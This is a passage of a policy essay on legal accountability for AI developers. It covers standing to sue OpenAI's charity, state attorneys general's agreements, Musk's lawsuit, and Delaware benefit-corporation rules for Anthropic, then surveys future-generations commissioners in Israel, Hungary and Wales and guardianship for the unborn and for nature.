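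Roughly, people can sue if they have a connection to the charity that the public lacks, and if few enough others share it that their lawsuits would not overwhelm the charity. A ChatGPT subscriber would probably not qualify, because hundreds of millions of people could make the same claim. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are much better placed to sue because they see internal information and would not be suing themselves as directors of the company. But directors rarely sue their colleagues, and they would probably lose their standing if they resigned in protest.

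### How two states negotiated with OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, starting in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that this kind of intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

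The attorneys general changed the plan without having to win a lawsuit. OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". An official objection could have delayed those changes and put the money at risk. OpenAI first agreed to keep the charity in control. Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, then negotiated the details for months and obtained 20 concessions by Not For Private Gain's count, including the safety committee's power to halt a release.

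This was a considerable achievement for two state offices, though their influence depended heavily on timing. OpenAI needed them not to object in 2025, but it can release a model without their approval.

The public could only ask the officials to act. The campaign group Public Citizen repeatedly urged Bonta to investigate, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent him a petition. People with other motives also appealed to him. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had asked Bonta to stop the conversion. OpenAI replied to the petition that many of its most powerful critics stood to "massively profit" if it failed.

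The officials also had their own states to think about. The agreement with the California Attorney General opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and its economic benefits to the state, worth more than a billion dollars a year. In the first term, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California. A state official would understandably want this, but it does not obviously benefit humanity. Someone who represents the whole world should not have to worry that a strict decision will drive a large employer from one state to another.

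### What the states can do about a breach

California has a right to regular information. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes. The notice does not count unless it includes all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days by withholding documents. Bonta can hire experts to examine a proposed change at the Foundation's expense.

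Notice does not give Bonta a veto. If he thought a change was unlawful, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge to stop it. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement sets no fines for breaking a term, so a party suing over a breach would usually ask the court to order compliance. Bonta also reserved all his other legal rights and made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

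Some breaches, such as a missed meeting or a report that never appeared, would be simple to prove. Showing that directors had thought about revenue when they approved a model would be much harder, unless someone had written it down. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach avoids this difficulty because the state can win without proving what benefits humanity.

An attorney general can also decide to do nothing. The office supervises many other charities, and its head may lose the next election or want the company's goodwill. In 2025, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival developer, xAI, tried to make up for this by applying to become a relator. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for him, applied with him.

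Bonta's office refused in April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), it explained that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own use. Musk's lawyers considered asking a state court to review the refusal. In June the office declined to reconsider, saying there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

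### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk had already sued in his own name in federal court in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk's standing depended on whether his donations had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the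 restructuring while the case continued. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

In the January 2026 ruling, she left the question of the conditions to be decided at trial, but held that a donor in Musk's position could sue. OpenAI had argued that Musk gave up any interest in the money by donating through funds that legally owned it. She rejected this because the funds had sent the money where he advised. She also let him rely on California law, even though the charity is incorporated in Delaware, because its headquarters and main activities are in California.

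This ruling helps donors more than the public. A donor enforces the conditions attached to the gift, and those conditions may not be what humanity needs. For example, if OpenAI built a model that could help people make biological weapons, one of Musk's conditions might require the company to publish it, even though the mission would probably require withholding it.

The case ended on the question of whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust and two years over unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, respectively. If he knew, or should have known, enough before the relevant date to sue, he was too late.

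Musk claimed he discovered the truth only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him proposed terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, without telling him how much it had moved out of the nonprofit.

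On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested Musk would have difficulty. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known is largely a question of fact.

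His complaint about precedent seems exaggerated, because the verdict was not an approval of what OpenAI had done. But time limits make it difficult to challenge a mission that changes slowly. Someone who sues after the first small step may have too little evidence, but by the time the breach is clear, the deadline may have passed. The attorney general has more time, because section 12596 of the California Government Code allows ten years for such cases.

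Musk may have had selfish reasons for suing, but the lawsuit also produced evidence that no regulator had made public, including testimony from Kolter and Bret Taylor about how the Foundation oversees the company. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that claiming to be committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI became a business three months later.

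### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has no controlling charity, so its public purpose depends on the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to balance profit against other interests, but they do not owe this duty to the public. OpenAI told California that its own PBC would provide "accountability to investors and other stakeholders", but only investors can sue over how directors strike that balance.

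Section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), requires plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. This rule covers every type of lawsuit over the balancing requirement, so, read literally, it would stop even an attorney general who owned no shares.

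The $2 million alternative greatly lowers the threshold for a company of Anthropic's size. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, a 2% holding would be worth $30 billion. At the offer price of $83, a $2 million holding is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could reach it together. If the price doubled, they would need only half as many shares.

OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so the 2% rule still applies there. If the Foundation's 22% stake is worth $190 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. A public offering would reduce the minimum stake needed to sue to $2 million, which may help campaigners.

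Anthropic's trust agreement is much harder to enforce, since most shareholders would need to hold 10% of certain votes for a year. But a lawsuit over how directors balance competing interests is less likely to change anything, because judges will rarely overrule directors who were informed and disinterested. Under section 365, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in Anthropic stock could still count as disinterested when voting on a profitable release.

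### What a shareholder would sue for

Most shareholders who sued would probably want the company to put more weight on profit and less on its mission. Suppose an investor owns $2 million of Anthropic shares and a safety delay lowers their price by 5%, so the investor loses $100,000. A lawsuit to prevent the delay might protect that money, while a lawsuit to lengthen it would cost legal fees and perhaps reduce the share price further. Section 367 allows either lawsuit, because directors can fail to balance competing interests by giving shareholders too little or too much.

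Some shareholders have other motives. A large pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so it would lose far more from an AI catastrophe that damaged all of them than from a delay at Anthropic. Employees who own shares may care about safety for its own sake. A campaign group could also buy shares to sue, but to sue on the company's behalf it would generally need to have owned them when the directors made the decision it was challenging.

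The OpenAI Foundation has a duty to the mission and owns far more than the 2% of OpenAI Group needed to sue the company's directors. It could also replace them, which would be simpler. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so in a lawsuit they would be suing themselves. Anthropic's trust does not have this conflict, but it owns only one share and probably cannot meet the minimum. It would have to use its votes on the board instead.

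### Whether more people should be able to sue

Musk's case shows why judges worry about wider standing. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants and Altman's removal from the board, which could have crippled a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Wider standing could also allow lawsuits by people with strange theories about AI, or by investors hoping to profit from a falling share price. Even a weak case takes up managers' time and may frighten off investors.

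Musk's case weakens one reply that supporters of wider standing can make, which is that judges can reject bad cases early. The verdict came 21 months after he filed, and the court needed a full jury trial to decide that he had sued too late. A company with less money might have settled a claim that it could have defeated.

Relator suits filter plaintiffs better, because the attorney general checks them before the case starts. California's reason for refusing Musk would not exclude a coalition of researchers who wanted no money and did not work for a competitor. A relator could also pay for lawyers that the state could not afford. The law could limit these cases to orders that make a charity follow its purpose, with any money going back to the charity. Rivals and speculators would then have much less reason to sue.

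Relators could help if the attorney general were too busy to sue, but not if the attorney general did not want the case brought. Relators who thought the 2025 agreement gave away too much would need permission from the office that negotiated it. A judge should be able to grant permission when the attorney general refuses, provided the applicant has no commercial interest and can point to a specific broken duty. Allowing such suits against Anthropic would also require a change in Delaware law, because its trust is not a charity and section 367 excludes everyone without enough shares.

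## Commissioners for future generations

A commissioner for future generations is a public officer who reviews government decisions for their effect on people not yet born. Ministers in the government of the day make these decisions, and the commissioner comments on them from outside that government. The commissioner is supposed to step in while the government is still deciding. Attorneys general and donors usually go to court after someone has broken a duty, and an ombudsman mainly waits for a living person to complain about something an official has already done.

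A parliamentary committee can also look far ahead, but its members depend on today's voters for their seats. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, which gives distant problems a regular place in its work. The committee's 17 members respond to a long-term report that the government produces once each parliamentary term. They also study subjects such as new technology, but they rarely handle bills.

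Israel, Hungary and Wales have each gone further and created a separate office.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent office | 2001 to 2006 | 2008 to 2011 | Since 2016 |
| Who chose the commissioner | The Speaker of parliament, from a shortlist | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Welsh ministers |
| Main powers | See every bill, demand information, take time to comment | Investigate complaints, go to court | Advise public bodies and review them; they must publish a response |
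| Resources | A separate line in parliament's budget | About 40 staff | About £1.6 million a year |
| Caseload | Whichever bills the commissioner chose | About 200 substantial cases a year | Two formal reviews in ten years, besides advice |
| What happened to it | Closed after one term | Became a deputy's post in a larger office | Still exists |

### Israel's power to take time

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commissioner in March 2001. A paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), which appeared online long after the office had closed, includes a translation of the law. The commissioner's remit covered a dozen fields, among them the environment, health, education, the economy and technology. Defence was not on the list, though a Knesset committee could add subjects. The process worked like this:

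1. The Knesset's staff sent the commissioner every bill, and its committees sent him all new regulations except confidential ones.
2. He decided which of them mattered for future generations and notified the Speaker or the committee concerned.
3. The committee's chair had to invite him to the debate and schedule it so that he had reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. A summary of his opinion on a bill went to the whole Knesset with the bill's other papers.

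The commissioner could also demand documents from any body that the state's auditor inspected, such as a ministry, local council or state-owned company. A minister could block a request that threatened national security, foreign relations or public safety, but the commissioner still received any harmless parts of the material.

The right to reasonable time mattered most, because the law set no limit in days. A commissioner who kept asking for more data could make a government miss its own deadline. Shlomo Shoham, the only person to hold the post, wrote that he rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, and that delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the view of the World Future Council,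 a campaign group, that the office had an informal veto. That seems too strong, since the Knesset could pass any bill once it had heard him.

Private pressure leaves few records, so it is hard to tell which laws Shoham changed. The office's own list of activities includes his seat on the steering committee for a new law on compulsory pensions, which followed a crisis in pension funds that had misjudged future trends. The office was meant to deal with this sort of problem, but the list does not show what the committee would have done without him.

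The Knesset took some steps to make the commissioner independent. Three of its members and three academics drew up the shortlist, and candidates had to have been out of active politics for the previous two years. The commissioner served for five years and could be reappointed. But the Knesset controlled his budget, and he was slowing down its work. It closed the office after a single term. In a later study, which the foundation quotes, the Knesset's researchers attributed the closure to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere.

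One member also complained that the commission had not separated giving members facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The objection is fair, because an adviser who reports only one total has already decided how much future people count, as the invented example of a delayed AI release showed. A commissioner could partly answer it by showing how the result changes under different assumptions and leaving the choice to elected members.

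### Hungary's ombudsman for people not yet born

According to Converge, a research project on sustainability, Hungary's office grew out of a campaign by the Hungarian nonprofit Protect the Future, which had the president's support. Parliament approved the post in December 2007. Three votes then failed before members agreed on a commissioner in 2008, according to an OECD presentation. They chose Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer.

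At that time Hungary had several specialised ombudsmen, including one for minorities and one for data protection, and Fülöp's office joined them. Fülöp told Lotherington, in an interview for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, that the office handled complaints from citizens and campaign groups, argued for future people's interests when parliament made laws, and did research as a kind of think tank. It had about 40 staff and 200 substantial cases a year, and many of the staff presumably did other work too.

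Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, called the commissioner's powers "strong and very specific". Fülöp, the commissioner, was more modest in an interview with Asquith, saying that his office lacked the powers of an executive agency but gave people a cheap alternative to going to court. The office could also argue that an official decision violated the rights of future generations even if the decision followed the letter of the law.

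Fülöp could investigate a case and take it to court, but he needed a judge or an official to change the result. Suppose a villager complained about a permit for a polluting factory. The villager could describe the smell and the noise, and Fülöp could speak for people who could not complain by adding the damage to groundwater that would appear in fifty years. The office's weakness was that people might never complain about problems that had no living victim.

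Hungary adopted a new constitution in 2011, and a single office replaced the separate ombudsmen from January 2012. Fülöp became a deputy and resigned that year, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. Parliament elected Marcel Szabó to succeed him in October 2012. Szabó left in 2016 to become a judge on the Constitutional Court. The deputy can still start or join investigations but no longer runs an independent office.

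The same constitution refers to the country's responsibility to its descendants and protects the living conditions of future generations, as the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development notes. Hungary strengthened its written commitment to future people at about the time it weakened the officer who represented them. Likewise, a broad promise in an AI company's founding document, such as a mission that names all humanity, doesn't protect the person whose job is to check whether the company keeps it.

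### The Welsh commissioner and the M4

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 covers ministers, local councils, health boards and other public bodies in Wales. Each must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. In doing so, it must consider the long term, try to prevent problems, involve the people affected, and coordinate its work internally and with others. The commissioner's main job is to promote this way of working.

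Section 20 of the Act gives the commissioner one stronger tool, a formal review of how a public body is doing this. The body must take part, supply evidence and respond publicly to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. Derek Walker, the present commissioner, told the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, for its review of the Act, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), that this is "not a strong power" but the strongest he has. Only his predecessor, Sophie Howe, has used it, twice. She said that threatening a review was sometimes enough to make a public body act. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, thought it unclear whether the two reviews had changed anything.

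The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The Welsh Government provides the money and is also the most important body the commissioner reviews. Under new accounting rules, Walker can no longer save money from one year to pay for a review in the next. The committee called this unacceptable and recommended that the parliament eventually take over the commissioner's appointment and funding.

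Howe's best-known intervention was against the Welsh Government's plan to relieve congestion by building a 23-kilometre section of the M4 south of Newport. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. In February 2017, Howe told the public inquiry that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and that there were better ways to spend £1 billion (Howe 2017, *Summary Proof of Evidence*). She had already called the plan "ill-conceived" (BBC News, *M4 relief road*). She also said that ministers were misinterpreting their own Act, which could set a "dangerous precedent" (BBC News, *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*).

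In its closing submission, the government called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). The government had a senior barrister and 23 expert witnesses, according to Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University who studied the inquiry. After 83 days of hearings, the inspector sided with the government. He found a "compelling case" for the road, thought new habitat could make up for the damage to the wetland, and rejected every alternative route or strategy objectors had proposed.

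In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, still refused to go ahead with the road. He explained in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019) that the cabinet had decided Wales could not afford it alongside its other plans, and that he gave the harm to the Gwent Levels more weight than the inspector had. He wrote that he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

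Howe welcomed the decision, which she had asked for, but it is weak evidence of her influence. Drakeford's letter does not mention her. It covers the main duties under the 2015 Act in one short paragraph, where he concludes only that refusing the road would not break them. The Act may have had some effect through the government's well-being objectives, which he lists among the things he considered.

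There are several other explanations for the refusal. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) shows that the estimated cost had risen to £1.57 billion and that ministers had declared a climate emergency a few weeks before the decision. Drakeford had also replaced a First Minister who supported the project. Environmental groups had made some of the same arguments as Howe. She may have helped make refusal politically acceptable, but the road might have been approved under the same Act if it had been cheaper or if someone else had been First Minister.

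### Why the Welsh results are hard to measure

The Auditor General for Wales checks how public bodies apply the Act and reports on all of them every five years. In 2020 he found that most had set their objectives differently because of the Act, though they often could not explain in detail how they had used all the required ways of working. According to Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), most bodies have since put their objectives into their main corporate strategies. But some have not reviewed them for a long time, and two of four new regional committees missed the legal deadline for publishing their objectives.

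Audit Wales concluded that the Act had changed conversations, planning and some daily decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". It was especially critical of the health service. Councils tended to report what they had done rather than what difference it had made, and many public bodies relied on annual savings to balance their budgets. Some obstacles were outside public bodies' control. For example, a council that learns its budget only a year at a time will struggle to plan for the next generation, even with a commissioner's advice.

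The Senedd committee also found mixed progress. Nearly 350 people took part in its public engagement. They generally knew little about the Act but liked its aims once someone explained them, and they often felt that public bodies had ignored their views. Walker accepted that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's language while carrying on as before.

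Even good results would be hard to attribute to the commissioner. Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the committee that it is hard to show the Act caused a particular decision. The Act applied to most of the main public bodies at about the same time, so there is no similar Welsh group to compare them with. The pandemic, Brexit and rising living costs then affected all of them. The Act's goals are also so broad that almost any sensible policy supports at least one. The commissioner's advice is only one part of a system that includes legal duties, audits and local partnerships, so even if the Act had an effect, the commissioner may not have caused it.

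Researchers could better evaluate the Act by studying the eight more bodies that came under it in June 2024. They could compare these bodies' budgets and plans before and after that date with those of similar bodies elsewhere in Britain. Eight is a small number, but the comparison would be more informative than asking officials whether they think about the future. The Welsh Government has done some early work on designing an evaluation but told the committee that it could not commit a later government to carrying it out.

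### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. It asks governments to consider future people when they make policy and encourages them to strengthen institutions for doing so. It is not legally binding and creates no commissioner, though it takes note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. Governments are due to review their progress in the General Assembly session that starts in 2028.

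The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, adopted its first strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026. Its announcement, *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), links the strategy to global efforts such as the UN declaration. According to the European Youth Portal, the strategy has 15 key actions and drew on almost a year of consultation, including a citizens' panel. Creatives Unite's *From Boomers to Zoomers* (2026) mentions an index of how well countries protect future generations, training material for officials, and a forum on population change.

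Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, is responsible for the strategy. His role is closer to a minister's than to the Welsh commissioner's, because he belongs to the body that proposes European laws and cannot review it from outside. Much of his work also concerns young people, who can already speak for themselves and whose interests may differ from those of people born in 2100.

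Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy is not binding. *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, by JESC, a Jesuit organisation that had campaigned for such a post, called it "a cautious first step". The index could become useful if it embarrassed governments that scored badly. But neither the strategy nor the UN declaration gives anyone the power to make governments, let alone companies, answer questions.

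### Whether strong offices get closed

Israel's commissioner could delay bills and Hungary's could go to court, and both lost their offices within about five years. The Welsh commissioner's office, which can mostly only advise, has lasted ten years. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop cited the Israeli case when they warned the Senedd committee about giving commissioners too much power. Howe, Walker and the Auditor General also preferred encouragement to tougher enforcement, though Howe wanted some additional powers.

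A plausible reason for the pattern is that a commissioner who blocks decisions annoys the politicians who control the office's budget and can abolish it. They tolerate advice more easily because they can ignore it. The reasons reported for the closure of the Israeli office support this explanation, and also suggest that a power can provoke opposition even if it is seldom used.

Hungary fits this pattern less well. The reform merged several ombudsmen's offices, including some unrelated to future generations, so Fülöp's powers may not have been its main cause. His post also survived in a weaker form. In Wales, the Labour Party passed the Act and then led the government throughout the Act's first ten years. An office's survival may therefore depend on whether the government supports it, not only on how much power it has.

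Three cases would be too few to show that weaker offices last longer, even if all three fitted that pattern. If two of the three offices were bound to close and chance alone decided which one lasted, the weakest would still survive one time in three.

Two other public bodies also weaken the pattern. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011, although the commission was mainly advisory. The Welsh Language Commissioner, who can set and enforce legal standards, has existed longer than the future generations commissioner. One difference may be that Welsh speakers would defend their commissioner at the next election. People born in 2100 cannot do that, so a commissioner for them probably needs more legal protection than most regulators.

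The cases suggest that an office is at risk when the people it obstructs can also close it. Such offices would be better protected if the body that funds and appoints the commissioner were separate from the body under review, and if abolishing the post required more than an ordinary majority. Making every such office weak would be a mistake, because an adviser whom everyone ignores may last for decades without helping anyone.

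The Senedd committee recommended that the next Welsh Government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions that go against the Act. Howe had proposed a more limited right to ask a court for help when a public body fails to comply with a section 20 review. Her version seems less likely to provoke a backlash, because a public body could avoid court by cooperating. Adopting it would also test whether a modest power to obstruct endangers an office.

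### Reviewing a private AI developer

None of the three offices was designed to supervise private companies, although people could complain to the Hungarian office about a company's activities. Israel's commissioner could demand documents only from bodies that the state auditor inspected. The Welsh Act covers public bodies, so OpenAI could decline to answer if Walker wrote to it about the risks of its next model.

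A law would first have to oblige developers to respond to the commissioner. The Welsh review is a reasonable model because it makes an organisation explain itself without letting the commissioner run it. But the process would have to be faster, since the M4 inquiry lasted 13 months and an AI developer may release several models in a year. A developer could give the commissioner notice of a major release and receive questions within, say, two weeks. It would then have to publish its answers before the release. A court could order it to answer, but the commissioner could not forbid the release.

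OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's directors can already delay a model's release, but neither has to explain publicly how it weighed people alive now against future people. A commissioner for future generations could require a public statement, like the posterity impact statements in Thompson's proposal for democratic trusteeship, and ask whether a later government could reverse the effects of the release.

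Companies could learn to write answers that sound good, as some Welsh officials have learned the vocabulary of their Act, so the commissioner would need to compare the answers with internal test results and risk assessments. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, because it may describe how to misuse a model or break into the company's systems. Israel's law offers a partial solution, because it let a minister withhold dangerous information but required the rest to go to the commissioner. With AI developers, too, somebody other than the company should decide what is too dangerous to share. The commissioner's staff could also read some documents that they were not allowed to publish.

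Those staff would be expensive. The Welsh office's annual budget is about what Anthropic earned every 17 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A commissioner with that budget could hire a few specialists but not repeat the company's tests. A fee on large developers could pay for more, provided a public body collected it and the companies had no say in how the commissioner spent it.

The commissioner's mandate would also need to define whom the office represents. *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers* (Fodor, 2013) studied four national offices and found that none worked with a precise definition of future generations. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues) likewise lists the difficulty of determining those people's interests among the reasons democracies neglect them. An officer advising a council on housing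 could work with a somewhat vague definition, but a company facing a legal order would have a much stronger reason to challenge it.

National boundaries are the hardest problem. *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (Lasky, Raz and colleagues, 2021), a bill to give Israel a new commission, defined future generations as unborn people who will belong to the state's population. That definition is natural for a national parliament, but a commissioner with that mandate would have no duty to a child born in Manila in 2080, even though an accident with an American model could harm that child as badly as one born in Israel.

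An American commissioner would have the clearest legal authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, but would face the same pressure to protect local jobs that California's attorney general faces. The European Union could instead require developers to answer the commissioner if they want to sell AI models in its market, which is large enough that most would probably comply. This would require a binding law, and the 2026 strategy is not one. A developer could also still release a model elsewhere first. Several countries could agree by treaty to share one commissioner and to enforce the duty to answer in their own courts. Any one government would then find it harder to close the office, but the treaty would have little effect on the largest American developers unless the United States joined or the other members controlled markets too valuable for those companies to give up.

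## Guardians for the unborn and for nature

A guardian acts in law for a ward, someone or something that cannot act for itself. A guardian usually has one ward and can make legal decisions for it, such as bringing a lawsuit or agreeing to a settlement, whereas a commissioner for future generations comments on policies that affect a whole country. Courts have long let guardians represent the unborn, mostly in cases about family money.

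### How a judge can consent for an unborn child

Suppose a trust holds £6 million. It pays the income to a father for life, and after his death his children will share the capital equally. He has two adult children and may have a third. All three want to divide the money now. English law generally lets beneficiaries change or end a trust if they are all adults and all agree, but a possible third child who does not exist cannot agree.

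In the 1954 *Chapman* case, Britain's highest court held that judges had no general power to agree for such a child. Parliament changed the law in response, as the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings (2016) explains. The UK Parliament's *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets a judge approve a change on behalf of children, some other people who cannot consent, and "any person unborn". With one narrow exception, the judge may do so only if the change would benefit the person concerned. The process usually works like this:

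1. The family's lawyers draft the change, and the adult beneficiaries decide for themselves whether to accept it.
2. A barrister speaks for the unborn and normally gives the judge a written opinion on whether the change is good for them.
3. The judge reads the main trust documents. Law Journals' *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020), a case note on a trust that dates from 1943 and may last until 2050, explains that summaries are not enough.
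4. The judge approves the change, refuses it or asks for different terms. In the *Swan* case, the court approved the changes with one amendment.

In the invented example, a third child would eventually receive about £2 million. A judge would refuse a plan that left this child nothing, but might accept one that set money aside until it was clear that the father would have no more children. Judges have accepted risks that a sensible adult would take in the same position. In *Duke of Somerset v Others* (Teverson, 2019), a case about a trust that a duke set up in 1971, the judge asked whether the plan "taken as a whole" was good for the unborn beneficiaries.

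The benefit does not have to be financial. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* includes a case in which a family wanted to move itself and its trust to Jersey for financial reasons. The court refused because it thought the children would be better off growing up in England.

American courts can appoint a guardian ad litem, a guardian for a single case, to represent people who are not yet born. Under section 305 of the Uniform Trust Code, a person who represents an unborn beneficiary may also consider benefits to living members of the family. This is reasonable when those relatives will raise the child, but the same rule would be a serious weakness in a guardian for people born in 2100, because almost any risk to them brings some benefit to the living.

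These arrangements work partly because the task is small. The judge knows what is in the fund, who could have a claim to it and what each person would receive under the old terms. The court also has authority over the trustees. Perhaps most importantly, the relatives cannot get what they want without the judge's approval, so they pay for the hearing and have a reason to offer fair terms. If the judge refuses, the old trust continues and the unborn child loses nothing. The nurse in Manila has no such protection, because an AI developer can release a model without anyone consenting on her behalf.

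### Stone's argument for guardians of rivers and forests

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed extending guardianship far beyond families. Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The law has repeatedly given rights to people and things that earlier lawyers thought could not have them, including children, women and corporations. Each change seemed unthinkable beforehand, so a proposal can sound absurd and still be right.
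2. To hold legal rights in the full sense, something must be able to start a case, the court must take injury to it into account, and any remedy must benefit it.
3. A stream fails all three tests. Only people who own land along it can sue, the court considers only their losses, and they keep the money.
4. A stream's inability to speak does not justify this. Corporations and infants cannot speak in court either, and lawyers speak for them.
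5. Courts already appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs. When someone shows that a natural object is in danger, a court should be able to appoint a guardian for it too.

Stone illustrated the third step with examples of losses that the law misses. If pollution costs 100 landowners $100 a year each, none of them may think it worth suing, although together they lose $10,000. Olson described the same problem in large groups. And if pollution does $10,000 of damage to the stream but the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000, the polluter may prefer to pay them and carry on. A guardian could claim for all these losses at once. Stone wrote that one could therefore see the stream's guardian as "the guardian of unborn generations", and of living people whose injuries are too distant or scattered for them to sue.

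He also thought guardians would be better plaintiffs than campaign groups. When a group loses, its members can form another one and sue again. If a guardian lost, the ruling would bind the stream, so the defendant would not have to fight the same case again. A permanent guardian would also get to know the ward's problems over many years.

Stone argued that people can judge what a river needs. He said he could tell when his lawn needed water more confidently than the Attorney General could tell whether the United States "wants" to appeal against a judgment. He also argued that nature needs its own guardians even if government departments already protect it, because those departments have several goals and many interest groups to satisfy. He pointed out that people want their own lawyer even when the government means well. California's agreement with OpenAI also serves more than one goal, since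 it protects local jobs as well as the charity's mission.

His proposal is weaker on who would supervise the guardian. In a footnote, he conceded that this problem is "particularly acute" when no identifiable person has a selfish reason to keep watch. He suggested that the attorney general supervise the guardian, as in charity law, but a lazy guardian would then go unchecked whenever the attorney general was too busy.

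Stone speculated that the law might one day treat "all mankind" as a single natural object for some purposes, but he accepted that the larger a ward is, the harder it is to say what it wants. A guardian can be fairly sure that a stand of pines would be better off without smog, but much less sure what would be good for the planet. Humanity poses a further difficulty because its members can say what they want, and they disagree.

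According to the USC Gould School of Law, US Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas cited the article favorably in 1972, when he dissented from a ruling that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had no standing to sue over a planned Disney resort.

### Children who sued for later generations

In March 1990, 43 Filipino children sued their country's environment department, asking a court to cancel every logging licence. They claimed to represent their own generation and "generations yet unborn". Their lawyer, Antonio Oposa, later explained in *In Defense of Future Generations* (Oposa, 1994) that he sued the department rather than the 92 companies with licences because he feared the companies would overwhelm him with legal work.

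A trial judge dismissed the case in 1991, but the Supreme Court revived it two years later. The court's opinion, *Oposa vs. Factoran* (Davide, 1993), relied on the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" in the Philippine constitution. The court reasoned that each generation has a duty to preserve such an ecology for the next, and that the children were performing that duty by asserting their own right. It had "no difficulty" in letting them sue for later generations as well.

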